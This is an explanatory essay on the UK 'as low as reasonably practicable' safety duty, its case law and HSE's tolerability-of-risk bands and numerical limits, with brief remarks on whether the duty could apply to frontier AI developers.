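# ALARP and the UK tolerability of risk framework, and whether the duty could bind frontier AI developers

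## What the ALARP duty and the tolerability framework are

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". British health and safety law requires the person or organisation responsible for a risk, the dutyholder, to keep adding precautions until the cost of any further one would be far out of proportion to the safety it would add. At that point the risk is ALARP, and the dutyholder can lawfully stop. The duty applies to joinery workshops as well as nuclear power stations, and it protects the public as well as employees.

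The name "ALARP" is often used for both a legal duty and a policy. Parliament created the duty in the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, and a company that breaches it commits a crime. The policy is the tolerability of risk framework, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main safety regulator, first published in 1988 to explain how it judges risks. The framework sorts risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company cannot be prosecuted for breaching the bands themselves.

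### The duty in the 1974 Act

Under section 2 of the Act, every employer must ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", which specialists shorten to SFAIRP. Section 3 requires employers to run their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people other than their employees to health or safety risks. Neither section sets risk bands or numerical limits, or uses the term ALARP, which comes from risk specialists. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its own staff, treats SFAIRP and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory wording.

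The 1974 Act qualifies the duty with "so far as is reasonably practicable" because nobody could obey an absolute duty to make work safe. The qualified duty still strongly favours safety. The Court of Appeal held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk, and section 40 of the Act requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

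Lawyers and regulators call this style of law goal-setting. Parliament states the result and leaves the company to choose the means. The alternative, prescriptive law, also specifies the means, such as a particular guard on a machine or a set level of light in a room. HSE says goal-setting lets companies pick the method that suits them and try new ones, but requires both companies and inspectors to judge whether the result is good enough.

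### Where goal-setting came from

Britain used to regulate workplace safety prescriptively. In May 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens, then head of the National Coal Board, to review the whole subject. The Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), opens its list of defects with "there is too much law". The committee counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of supporting regulations, which seven inspectorates enforced on behalf of five government departments. These laws still did not cover some five million workers. Rules from 1902 on making felt hats remained in force, as did rules for a lead-making process that no one used any longer. A new regulation under the Factories Act took five years on average to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen.

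The committee's deeper objection was that this mass of rules had led managers and workers to think of safety as a matter of detailed instructions from outside. In its view, the main responsibility lay with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It also doubted that the old method would keep working. Deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the figures showed no clear trend within the 1960s, and the committee suspected a plateau.

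Its remedy was a single Act that would open with the basic duties of employers and employees. Regulations under the Act would state only objectives wherever practicable. Technical methods would go into codes of practice, which experts could revise quickly as knowledge changed. Victorian-style pollution law offered a model. Factories had to use "the best practicable means" to stop noxious smoke, and the chief inspector published the standards that would normally satisfy him.

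Some witnesses feared that this would weaken control. The committee replied that it was "not advocating a slacker approach" and that inspectors, freed from trivial rules, could concentrate on serious dangers. It still kept a place for prescriptive rules, because it accepted the record on power presses as strong evidence that they can work. After detailed regulations came in during 1965, reported accidents at those machines fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The 1974 Act also kept a place for prescriptive rules, and many regulations made under it still impose absolute requirements.

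Opinion on Robens remains split between admirers who think the change transformed British safety and critics who think the philosophy naive, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Reflections on Robens*. The critics have a point that matters for extending the duty to any new industry, because goal-setting lets the company make the first judgment of what is enough. That is tolerable only if some regulator knows the business well enough to disagree.

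### The regulators: HSE and ONR

HSE, set up in 1975, is that regulator for most British workplaces. Its inspectors enforce the Act in factories, on building sites and at major chemical works, while local authorities cover most shops, offices and restaurants. HSE also publishes guidance on what it considers reasonably practicable in particular trades, and prosecutors can put that guidance before a court. Older documents also mention the Health and Safety Commission, a separate body that oversaw HSE and made policy until 2008. Its members represented employers, workers and the public.

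Nuclear sites have their own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Nuclear inspectors worked inside HSE for decades. The government made them an agency of HSE in 2011, and ONR (2014) announced its conversion into an independent public corporation under the Energy Act 2013. ONR regulates safety and security at nuclear sites, the safeguards that track nuclear material, and the transport of radioactive material. No one may run a nuclear plant without a site licence from ONR. It also enforces the 1974 Act on those sites, so reactor operators have the same general duty as other employers. The energy department replaced the work and pensions department as ONR's sponsor on 1 August 2026, but according to ONR's *Working with government*, ONR keeps sole authority over its regulatory decisions.

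### From Sizewell B to a general framework

The bands originated in a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station. In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build a type of reactor new to Britain at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, chaired the inquiry from 1983 to 1985, and the government published his report in January 1987. In it he recommended that the station go ahead and asked HSE to draw up and publish guidance on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable, for individuals and for society. He reasoned that public opinion ought to underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public did not have enough information to form an opinion.

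This was an unusual request. Many experts believed that risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for a general audience. Others thought that most people wanted to hear that there was no risk at all, and that open discussion would only stir up objections. HSE agreed with Layfield. In December 1987 a minister told the Commons that HSE planned a discussion document for the new year (Hansard, 1987), and in February 1988 HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). HSE wrote it for the general public and took the position that the people who would have to bear a risk should have the last word on whether it is tolerable, and that the experts' job was to give them the best technical advice available.

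HSE invited comments and printed all of them. A second inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the document closely and largely accepted it. HSE issued a revised edition in 1992. By then regulators were already applying the approach to other major industrial hazards, without assuming that the nuclear limits would suit every industry.

The last step was to extend the nuclear framework to every kind of risk under the 1974 Act. HSE published a draft in May 1999, received more than 150 responses, and issued the final version as *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which safety engineers call R2P2. Many companies wanted to use the draft as a manual for their own decisions, and HSE added a warning to the final version that the document explains how HSE decides and that companies should look elsewhere for instructions. HSE repeats the warning in its current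 *Expert guidance on risk management*, which describes R2P2 as "not a guide to making a risk assessment". Even so, engineers in many industries now draw the three bands as if they were the law.

### The three bands

HSE draws the framework as an upside-down triangle, with risk increasing towards the top. Height in the triangle depends on both the risk to individuals and what HSE calls societal concerns, meaning the wider public reaction to hazards such as a rail disaster or a nuclear accident.

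The top band is the intolerable one, which R2P2 labels "unacceptable". HSE would rule out an activity in this band whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue, as when firefighters enter a burning building. Outright bans are rare, but one covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, which makes workers' exposure very difficult to control.

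The lowest band, "broadly acceptable", covers risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. HSE does not usually press for further reductions here, but the duty still applies. HSE's policy on this has tightened. In 1992 it wrote that such risks "need not claim attention", and in 2001 it added that dutyholders must still reduce them wherever reasonably practicable.

The tolerable band lies between the two, and most of the argument is about it. An activity may stay in the band if the operator assesses the risk properly, acts on the results, reduces the risk to ALARP, and reviews it periodically in case new knowledge or equipment makes further reduction practicable. HSE puts the top of the band at about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a worker being killed and the bottom at about 1 in a million, but insists that these figures are guidelines.

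HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. To accept a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is", as a household may accept the risk from its electric wiring. To tolerate a risk, as people who live near a chemical works do, is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while continuing to watch it and reduce it further where possible. HSE added in 2001 that tolerability refers to the willingness of society as a whole to live with the risk, so a risk can count as tolerable even though some of those exposed to it would never have agreed to it. That is a real weakness if one takes Layfield's democratic reasoning seriously. HSE's answer is largely procedural, relying on Parliament, public consultation and open publication of its criteria in place of individual consent.

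The Act does not set out bands, but HSE explains that it uses them because each simpler rule fails when applied everywhere. A fixed limit for everyone protects individuals but can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases and very expensive precautions. A rule that companies must always install the best available technology ignores cost, and would require furniture makers to work in the sterile conditions of a medicines factory. Weighing costs against benefits avoids both problems but sets no upper bound on risk. The framework combines the three rules by applying a limit in the top band, weighing costs against benefits in the rest, with a tilt towards safety, and taking good technical practice into account throughout.

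### An example: the machine guard

Suppose a small workshop has a cutting machine with an exposed blade, and one employee uses it for ten minutes a week. That employee's yearly chance of being killed by the machine could well be under one in a million. Judged by that figure alone, the risk falls in the broadly acceptable band, and the owner might conclude that a guard is unnecessary.

The owner would be wrong. R2P2 uses almost this case as an example. Where good practice calls for a guard on moving parts, the guard must be there "however short the period the machine is being used". A guard is cheap, it works, and the trade has long regarded it as normal, so no one could show that its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. The numbers also cover only deaths, while the injuries from an unguarded blade are mostly severed fingers.

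The owner also cannot get round the problem by splitting the work among five people so that each runs a fifth of the risk. HSE usually assesses risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, partly to prevent this.

Once the guard is on, the owner might consider replacing the machine with a fully enclosed automatic one at many times the price. Here the low band does help the owner, because little risk remains for the new machine to remove. The owner has a good chance of showing that the price is grossly disproportionate to that reduction in risk, and in that case may lawfully keep the old machine. If the machine regularly killed its operators, and no guard or other change could prevent it, the price of a replacement would be no defence for continuing to use it. HSE would treat the risk as intolerable and consider a ban.

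### Frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. But there is no agreed maximum probability of a stated harm above which a model may not go ahead, so a rule requiring developers to stay below the limit could not be enforced.

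The British duty can apply without such a number. Parliament imposed it fourteen years before HSE published its bands, and it applies to one measure at a time, so a regulator would not have to decide how much risk is too much before demanding that a developer explain why it had refused a particular safeguard. But as HSE pointed out in 2001, weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A developer could take every reasonably practicable precaution and still be running a risk that the public would not accept.

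## What "reasonably practicable" requires in law

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Judges gave the phrase its meaning, mostly in older cases where injured workers or their widows sued for compensation. *Reasonably practicable*, a chapter in a legal casebook, notes that those cases still influence how courts read the 1974 Act, although nobody can claim compensation for a breach of its general duties.

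The older safety laws imposed duties of three strengths. Some were absolute, and others required every "practicable" precaution, which Lord Diplock explained in *Haigh v Charles W. Ireland* (1974) as every step that was physically possible, however much time, money and effort it took. More often the law required only what was "reasonably practicable", and courts had to decide how far "reasonably" weakened the duty.

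### Edwards v National Coal Board (1949)

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and no inspection would have found it. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

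The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. The road was 400 yards long, and about half of it already had supports along the sides.

The Board argued that because nobody could tell where a glassy slant lay, the only protection would be to prop or line every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which was an impossible burden. The widow's lawyers replied that cost was no defence. They said the exception covered accidents that an owner could not have prevented, and did not excuse an owner who left walls unsupported to save money. They added that if the court did count the cost of supporting the roads, it also had to count all the miners whom the supports would protect.

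The trial judge sided with the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. All three appeal judges accepted that cost could be a defence, though Lord Justice Singleton was plainly reluctant. Lord Justice Asquith set out the comparison that HSE still quotes. The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if there is a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith also said that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

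Asquith was building on Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938). There, an engineer had taken the guard off a mine machine for a few minutes to repair and test it, and another worker put his hand in the machinery. Atkin excused the owner because the machine was unguarded for so short a time and the trouble and expense of any other protection were "so disproportionate". Asquith added the word "gross", which a Supreme Court judge criticised 62 years later.

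The Board lost because it had not made the comparison. CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), reports that the Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial support. The Board also gave the court no evidence of what timbering the road would cost.

The judges disagreed about how much of the mine to look at. Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died, and saw no reason why the owners could not have secured its whole length while building it. Lord Justice Tucker also looked mainly at that part of the mine, but he would have listened to evidence about the rest. The Board could have shown, for example, that it had a plan to secure all the roads it had inherited, that some areas had priority, and that it could not reasonably have reached this one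 in time. Asquith thought the Board's evidence was insufficient on either basis. From the judgments, I think the widow's lawyers had the strongest argument here, because an owner who counts the cost of supports in every mine must also count the lives there.

### Forty years without a number

*Edwards* set no figure for how much risk is too much, and courts applied it for almost forty years before HSE published one. The courts compared a particular precaution with a particular danger. In *McCarthy v Coldair* (1951), a ten-foot ladder slipped on a semi-glazed factory floor and injured an electrician. Lord Justice Denning said that putting a man at the foot of every ladder, however short, would burden industry out of proportion to the risk, but that on a floor this slippery the factory should have had someone hold the ladder or braced it with a heavy object.

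In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords considered another roof fall. Marl, a soft, clayey rock, had fallen in a gypsum mine and killed a workman. The cause was a slickenside, a smooth surface inside the rock along which it can slip. The regulations required the company to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company had tested the roof by tapping it but had not used props.

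This time the employer won. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare and that propping would have taken considerable trouble and expense but given only partial protection. Hidden flaws in the rock had caused the deaths in both cases, but in *Marshall* the court had evidence of what propping would have cost and achieved.

In Lord Reid's own formulation, an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and courts should be slow to find it unreasonable when lives may be at stake. This test favours safety, though he did not use the phrase "gross disproportion".

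### Sections 2, 3 and 40 of the 1974 Act

Edwards's widow had sued for damages, but when Parliament carried the phrase "reasonably practicable" into the 1974 Act, it made a breach a crime that the state prosecutes.

Section 3 protects visitors, neighbours and contractors' employees, among others. It is less clear whether it also covers people harmed by a company's AI model. A company can break section 2 or section 3 even if nobody is hurt. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" means the possibility of danger.

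Section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the prosecution must prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Once the prosecution has proved the risk, the accused must prove the defence of reasonable practicability, but only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords rejected defendants' argument that this reversal of the burden of proof conflicts with the presumption of innocence in Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, a summary of the judgment, reports that the judges thought the reversal proportionate and compared employers with other businesses in regulated trades. The reversal also has a practical justification, because a company knows which precautions it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected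 them, while an inspector who arrives after an accident often does not.

### What the prosecution must prove: R v Chargot (2008)

*Chargot* is also the leading case on what the prosecution must prove. According to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse*, Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Limited, was fatally injured while driving a dumper truck on 10 January 2003. Investigators found failings in how the site managed safety but never established exactly what caused the accident. Prosecutors charged Chargot under section 2, Ruttle Contracting (the principal contractor) under section 3, and a director of both companies under section 37. Section 37 makes senior officers personally guilty if their company's offence happened with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

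A jury convicted all three. They appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove each act or omission, because a vague allegation of risk left them unable to prepare a defence.

The House of Lords dismissed the appeals. The prosecution must prove that the company did not achieve the result the Act requires, but it need not prove specific breaches. It must also give the defendants fair notice of the case against them, which LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a note from a London solicitors' association, calls the overriding test. In *Chargot*, an indictment that referred to risks from driving or using dumper trucks gave enough notice. The risk also has to be material, because the Act is not aimed at trivial or fanciful dangers.

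In a passage reproduced by SHP, a magazine for safety professionals, Lord Hope said that when someone is injured at work, "the facts will speak for themselves". Without an injury, he said, the prosecution must "identify and prove the respects in which there was a breach of duty", and will probably need more evidence than an assertion that a risk existed. This distinction matters for any industry whose worst accident has not happened yet, because an inspector who wants to prosecute before anyone is hurt needs to understand the hazard well enough to explain what is wrong.

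Even when someone has died, prosecutors tend not to rely on the death alone. In *R v EGS* (2009), a section 3 case over a death involving remotely operated gates, the prosecution relied on the death and also alleged breaches of regulations, European norms, British Standards and codes of practice, according to the judgment on The National Archives site. Published standards help a court see what a careful company would have done.

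### Penalties

The Crown Court can impose an unlimited fine on a company that breaches section 2 or 3. In *Chargot*, the director had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs, according to *R v Chargot*, a note by the law firm CMS. CMS adds that the director could have faced up to two years in prison if the offence had taken place after the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 came into force.

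An injured worker gets no compensation from a prosecution under the general duties and usually has to bring a separate claim for negligence. The British government has defended its reliance on criminal law on the grounds that criminal penalties deter employers more than damages, which they can insure against.

### The European Commission's challenge

The government made that argument in Luxembourg, where it had to defend the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" itself. In 1989 the European Community adopted a directive on safety at work, which member states had to put into effect. Article 5(1) required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", without limiting the duty to what was reasonably practicable. Britain and Ireland had asked for that limit during the drafting but did not get it. ETUI-REHS, a trade union research institute, counts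 this among the setbacks Britain suffered because of its unyielding negotiating stance.

The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court in 2005, arguing that an employer should remain responsible for the consequences of any event at work that harms workers. The directive let states make exceptions only for unforeseeable circumstances outside the employer's control, or for exceptional events that no amount of care could have prevented. British law gave employers a much broader defence, because they could argue that a precaution cost too much. The Commission said this conflicted with the directive's preamble, under which safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations".

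The British government replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and left each state to decide what liability should follow an accident. It also stressed that its own law was strict. Employers were automatically liable under the criminal law unless they could prove that the sacrifice needed to avoid a risk was grossly disproportionate to it, and courts ignored an employer's finances when judging this. The government added that Britain had long had one of the lowest rates of workplace accidents in the Community.

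The European Court of Justice, in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), dismissed the Commission's case. The court first considered liability after an accident. It held that Article 5(1) sets out a general duty of safety without specifying a form of liability, so it does not require states to hold employers liable when they are not at fault. The drafting history did not help the Commission either. Britain and Ireland had wanted the "reasonably practicable" qualification because their courts would have enforced an absolute duty to the letter. The rejection of that qualification did not prove that the other states wanted liability without fault.

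The Commission also complained that the British wording weakened the duty itself. But it accepted that employers did not have to remove all risk, and even that an employer could assess a risk as so small that no precautions were necessary. Having accepted this, it could not explain clearly what the duty required beyond what British law already did. The court held that the Commission had not met its burden of proof.

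The European Court decided that the Commission had failed to prove its case, which is weaker than finding that the British test was strict enough. HSE overstated the ruling in its press release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), by presenting it as an endorsement of a key part of British law. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "more than usually Delphic obscurity". McDonald warned in the *New Law Journal* that the Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had supported dismissal but left doubts about the British wording. Britain has since left the European Union, so the Commission can no longer bring such a case.

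### Baker v Quantum Clothing and the "unjustified gloss"

A judge in Britain's highest court criticised the gross disproportion test four years after the government had relied on it in Luxembourg. The claimant, Mrs Baker, had worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory since 1971. Until 1989 her daily noise exposure was between 85 and 90 decibels, and she lost some of her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90. She sued for negligence and under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

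The Court of Appeal held that the statutory duty was stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, and that employers had been breaching it since 1978. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). The majority held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the knowledge and standards of the time. An average employer who followed the code was therefore not liable for noise at this level before 1990. Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, dissenting, thought that the material available by 1976 should have alerted employers to the danger, and that ear protection would not have been unduly expensive.

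Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, called the gross disproportion test from *Edwards* "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the statute required employers only to show that they had done all that was reasonably practicable. On his reading, an employer could perhaps refuse a measure whose cost was clearly, but not grossly, out of proportion to the risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether lower courts must follow this remark. Lower courts are bound only by the reasoning that was necessary to a higher court's decision. Anything else a judge says is *obiter dictum*, which later courts may find persuasive but can decline to follow.

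There is a good case that Lord Mance's remark was only a comment. The employers won because they had followed a respected official code, so the court did not need to decide how far the cost of a precaution must exceed its benefit. The claim was a civil one under an older Act, and the court's summary of the decision does not mention the remark. Against this, the remark came in the lead judgment, Lord Saville agreed with that judgment and Lord Dyson concurred in the result. The 1974 Act also uses the words Lord Mance was interpreting. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, attributes the criticism to the court as a whole.

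The first view looks stronger. HSE has kept the gross disproportion test in its guidance, last updated in April 2023. Nail also reports that in November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended legislation to replace the test with one of proportionality, which would hardly be necessary if *Baker* had already changed the law. Still, a company facing a large fine would have good reason to cite Lord Mance, and a court would have to take the argument seriously.

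### What counts on each side of the comparison

Asquith counted money, time and trouble as sacrifices. HSE gives the example of the daily expense and supervision needed to make sure employees wear ear defenders. Time can also mean the time an employer needs to introduce a measure. In *Baker*, the Supreme Court allowed average employers two years to introduce protection after the risk became generally known, whereas the Court of Appeal had allowed six to nine months.

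The risk side of the comparison includes both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Asquith himself got this wrong soon after *Edwards*, in a negligence case about a garage mechanic who had the use of only one eye and was blinded when a chip of metal flew into it. Asquith thought the employer owed him no more care than any other mechanic, because his disability did not make an accident more likely. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords unanimously rejected that reasoning, and a majority held the employer liable for failing to give him goggles.

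A struggling company has to take the same precautions as a rich one with the same hazard, although a court may consider its finances when setting a fine. The British government told the European Court of Justice that the test of reasonable practicability is objective and excludes "any consideration of the employer's financial position". Denning had made the same point in *Christmas v General Cleaning Contractors* (1951), a negligence case about a window cleaner who fell from a sill. He said that employers who could not afford proper safeguards for dangerous work should not ask people to do it. The House of Lords upheld the result on narrower grounds and was less sure that ladders or safety belts were reasonable for the whole trade.

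It is less clear whether the wider social benefit of the work counts, though it can in negligence. In a 1954 appeal (reproduced on BAILII, a free online law library), a fireman sued after his team had to carry a heavy jack on a lorry that was not fitted for it, because the only suitable vehicle was out on other duties. The Court of Appeal held that the risk was justified because the team was on its way to save a trapped woman. Asquith had reasoned similarly in 1946, observing that limiting every train to five miles an hour would prevent accidents but slow national life intolerably.

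His formula in *Edwards* compares the risk with the sacrifice involved in a precaution. It does not weigh such benefits separately, and the value of the coal was not part of the comparison. A company could still argue that a particular precaution would destroy some public benefit, as a five-mile-an-hour limit on trains would for passengers, and ask the court to treat that loss as part of the sacrifice. *Baker* supports this argument a little, because it brought the statutory test closer to negligence. But the company would have to show what the public would lose from that particular precaution, and could not refuse a cheap safeguard merely because its work as a whole was valuable.

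## The numerical limits for one person and for accidents that kill many

Courts applied the duty for decades without saying how much risk is too much. That is harder for a regulator licensing a reactor or advising a council about new houses beside a chemical works. In R2P2, HSE gave three numbers for individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills one particular or hypothetical person. A worker's risk is intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year. For members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

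HSE gave a fourth number for societal risk, which covers accidents that kill many people at once. A site can stay within all the limits on risk to one person and still exceed this one.

### How HSE chose the individual limits

HSE worked out the individual limits for nuclear power and explained them in the 1992 edition of its tolerability document. For workers, HSE began with the few radiation workers whose yearly dose came near 15 millisieverts, which official advisers said nobody should regularly exceed. Their risk was probably close to that of offshore oil workers, miners at the coalface and roofers. Gaps in the statistics made the comparison rough, but HSE concluded that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It made that the limit for any substantial group of workers over a large part of their working lives. Only fishermen and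 some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk.

The worker limit therefore matches the risk that workers in the most dangerous British trades already faced. This made it realistic, since no large industry would have had to close. The match is weak evidence that the risk is fair, because miners and roofers may have accepted it for lack of better work. A worker who spent forty years at the limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. According to the same document, a 20-year-old man had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying from any cause within the year, so a job at the limit would more than double his risk.

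HSE relied more on judgement to set the limit for the public. It observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be far lower than the risks they choose, and wrote that it "seems clear" the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE did not calculate the factor of ten, and the resulting limit happened to equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

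Michael Barnes, the barrister who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted stricter figures. He suggested that the average risk to workers on a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE objected that the average would change with the number of temporary staff or office workers the operator counted. Barnes also proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant but adopted Barnes's figure, which was ten times stricter, as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

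HSE set the broadly acceptable level at a yearly risk of death of one in a million, after looking at risks that people hardly notice. That is about the chance of dying from an electric shock at home, and about a hundredth of the chance of dying on the roads. HSE thought that a risk this small does not change how people behave, provided they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions.

In 2001 HSE added that everyone already faces a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. An extra risk of one in a million a year increases that by one part in ten thousand. HSE also said that electricity, by providing light, heat and power for life-support machines, saves many more lives than it takes. This helps to justify electricity, but it is a weaker argument for an activity whose benefits go mainly to people who do not live near it. HSE had warned in 1992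 that people can feel quite differently about two hazards that are equally likely to kill them.

### Why the limits rarely decide a case

HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers died in farming, forestry and related trades, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying (including offshore oil and gas), and 1 in 21,400 in construction. In services the figure was about 1 in 389,000. Some jobs, such as roofing and diving, are riskier than these averages suggest, but most British industry was far below the worker limit. HSE had derived its limits from the activities that are hardest to control. It also found that a hazard bad enough to approach them usually causes public concern, which tends to decide whether the risk is tolerated before the limit is applied.

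Public concern can also override the lower limit. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning, averaged over the population of Great Britain, was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks, and their tenants, many of them young, ran a higher risk than average. HSE still took enforcement action against such landlords.

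This is one reason HSE calls the figures "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". Another is that the estimates are too uncertain to support a legal limit. In 1992 HSE told readers not to take literally a calculated one-in-a-million chance of reactor failure. The figure meant only that failure was about a hundred times less likely than events people can judge from experience, such as dying in a car crash this year.

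The numbers also cover only deaths, and for many hazards nobody can calculate a probability. HSE explained in 2001 that, for most harmful chemicals at work, scientists could not say how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma. HSE still set upper limits on the concentration of chemicals in the air. For a dangerous substance with no known safe level, it normally set the limit at the lowest exposure that was reasonably practicable in the work where control was hardest. Exposure above that limit was intolerable, and employers had to reduce exposure as far below the limit as was reasonably practicable. Regulators can therefore define the top band without a probability if experts can agree on something else to measure.

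### The hypothetical person

To calculate an individual risk, an assessor first has to decide whose risk it is. HSE usually uses a hypothetical person with a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a healthy worker who breathes a chemical for exactly forty hours a week. The Act covers the possibility of danger, so HSE can act before anyone is exposed, when there is no exposed person to assess. Even when people are exposed, their age, health and habits affect their risk, so assessing each of them separately would take a great deal of work and produce results that are difficult to combine.

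Assessing a hazard usually requires more than one such hypothetical person. For the risk from radiation outside a nuclear site, HSE described three. One might be a child who never leaves the nearest house and so receives the most direct radiation. Another regularly eats as much as anyone plausibly could of the local food most affected by the site's discharges. The third stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release, in the worst possible weather.

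HSE deliberately assumes that these hypothetical people are more exposed than real neighbours, so that the calculation does not understate the risk. Real neighbours go out, buy food from elsewhere and would take shelter or leave in an emergency. In 1992 HSE reported an estimate for a plant that only just met HSE's original nuclear safety principles. The most exposed hypothetical person had about a one in a million chance per year of a fatal cancer from accidents, before any allowance for events that are hard to predict. HSE thought the risk to a real person living nearby was much lower.

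The method also lets people compare themselves with the hypothetical person and judge whether their own risk is higher or lower. Its weakness is that the assessor chooses the assumptions. If the hypothetical worker is assumed to spend twenty hours a week near the hazard instead of forty, the calculated risk may halve even though nothing in the factory has changed. HSE therefore expects a check that the people actually exposed fit the profile, and stricter precautions if they do not.

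### ONR's Basic Safety Levels and Objectives

Nuclear inspectors need these limits in another form because much of what they assess is radiation dose. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) marks the top of the tolerable band with a Basic Safety Level and the bottom, where risk becomes broadly acceptable, with a Basic Safety Objective. Targets 1 to 3 cover doses from normal operation, and targets 4 to 9 cover faults and accidents.

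Turning a risk into a dose takes one division. Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts, a unit that takes account of the harm different kinds of radiation do to the body. In 1992 HSE equated a dose of 1 millisievert, a thousandth of a sievert, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of death. That is the same as a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. For a neighbour of a nuclear site whose risk is to stay at one in a million a year, the sum is:

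0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

This matches ONR's 2014 Basic Safety Objective for a person outside the site. ONR (2026) has proposed renaming the objective a "Regulatory Focus Level" and raising it to 0.1 millisieverts.

The calculation assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at tiny doses, and that a cancer death late in life counts the same as a sudden death in an accident. HSE estimated in 1992 that someone who dies from radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, and someone who dies in an accident about 35. HSE suggested that if lost years are what matter, a radiation death could count as 0.43 of an accidental one. The same one-in-a-million risk would then correspond to a dose of nearly 0.05 millisieverts.

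ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, puts the Basic Safety Level for any person's risk of death from radiation in an accident at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the lower level at 1 in a million. It also limits how often accidents may give people outside the site a dose of a given size. At the Basic Safety Level, doses of 10 to 100 millisieverts may occur up to once in 100 years, and the permitted frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in dose, to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts.

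ONR asks for realistic estimates when inspectors compare a plant with these figures, because HSE derived the original limits from industries' actual accident records. An estimate that used cautious assumptions at every step would overstate the plant's risk and make the comparison unfair.

A plant that exceeds a Basic Safety Level does not automatically have to close, because ONR says its framework "has no legal status". An older plant may exceed the level because it was built to earlier standards or has deteriorated. Its operator may keep running it only by showing that no further risk reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors should also ask for a plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting the plant or restricting its work.

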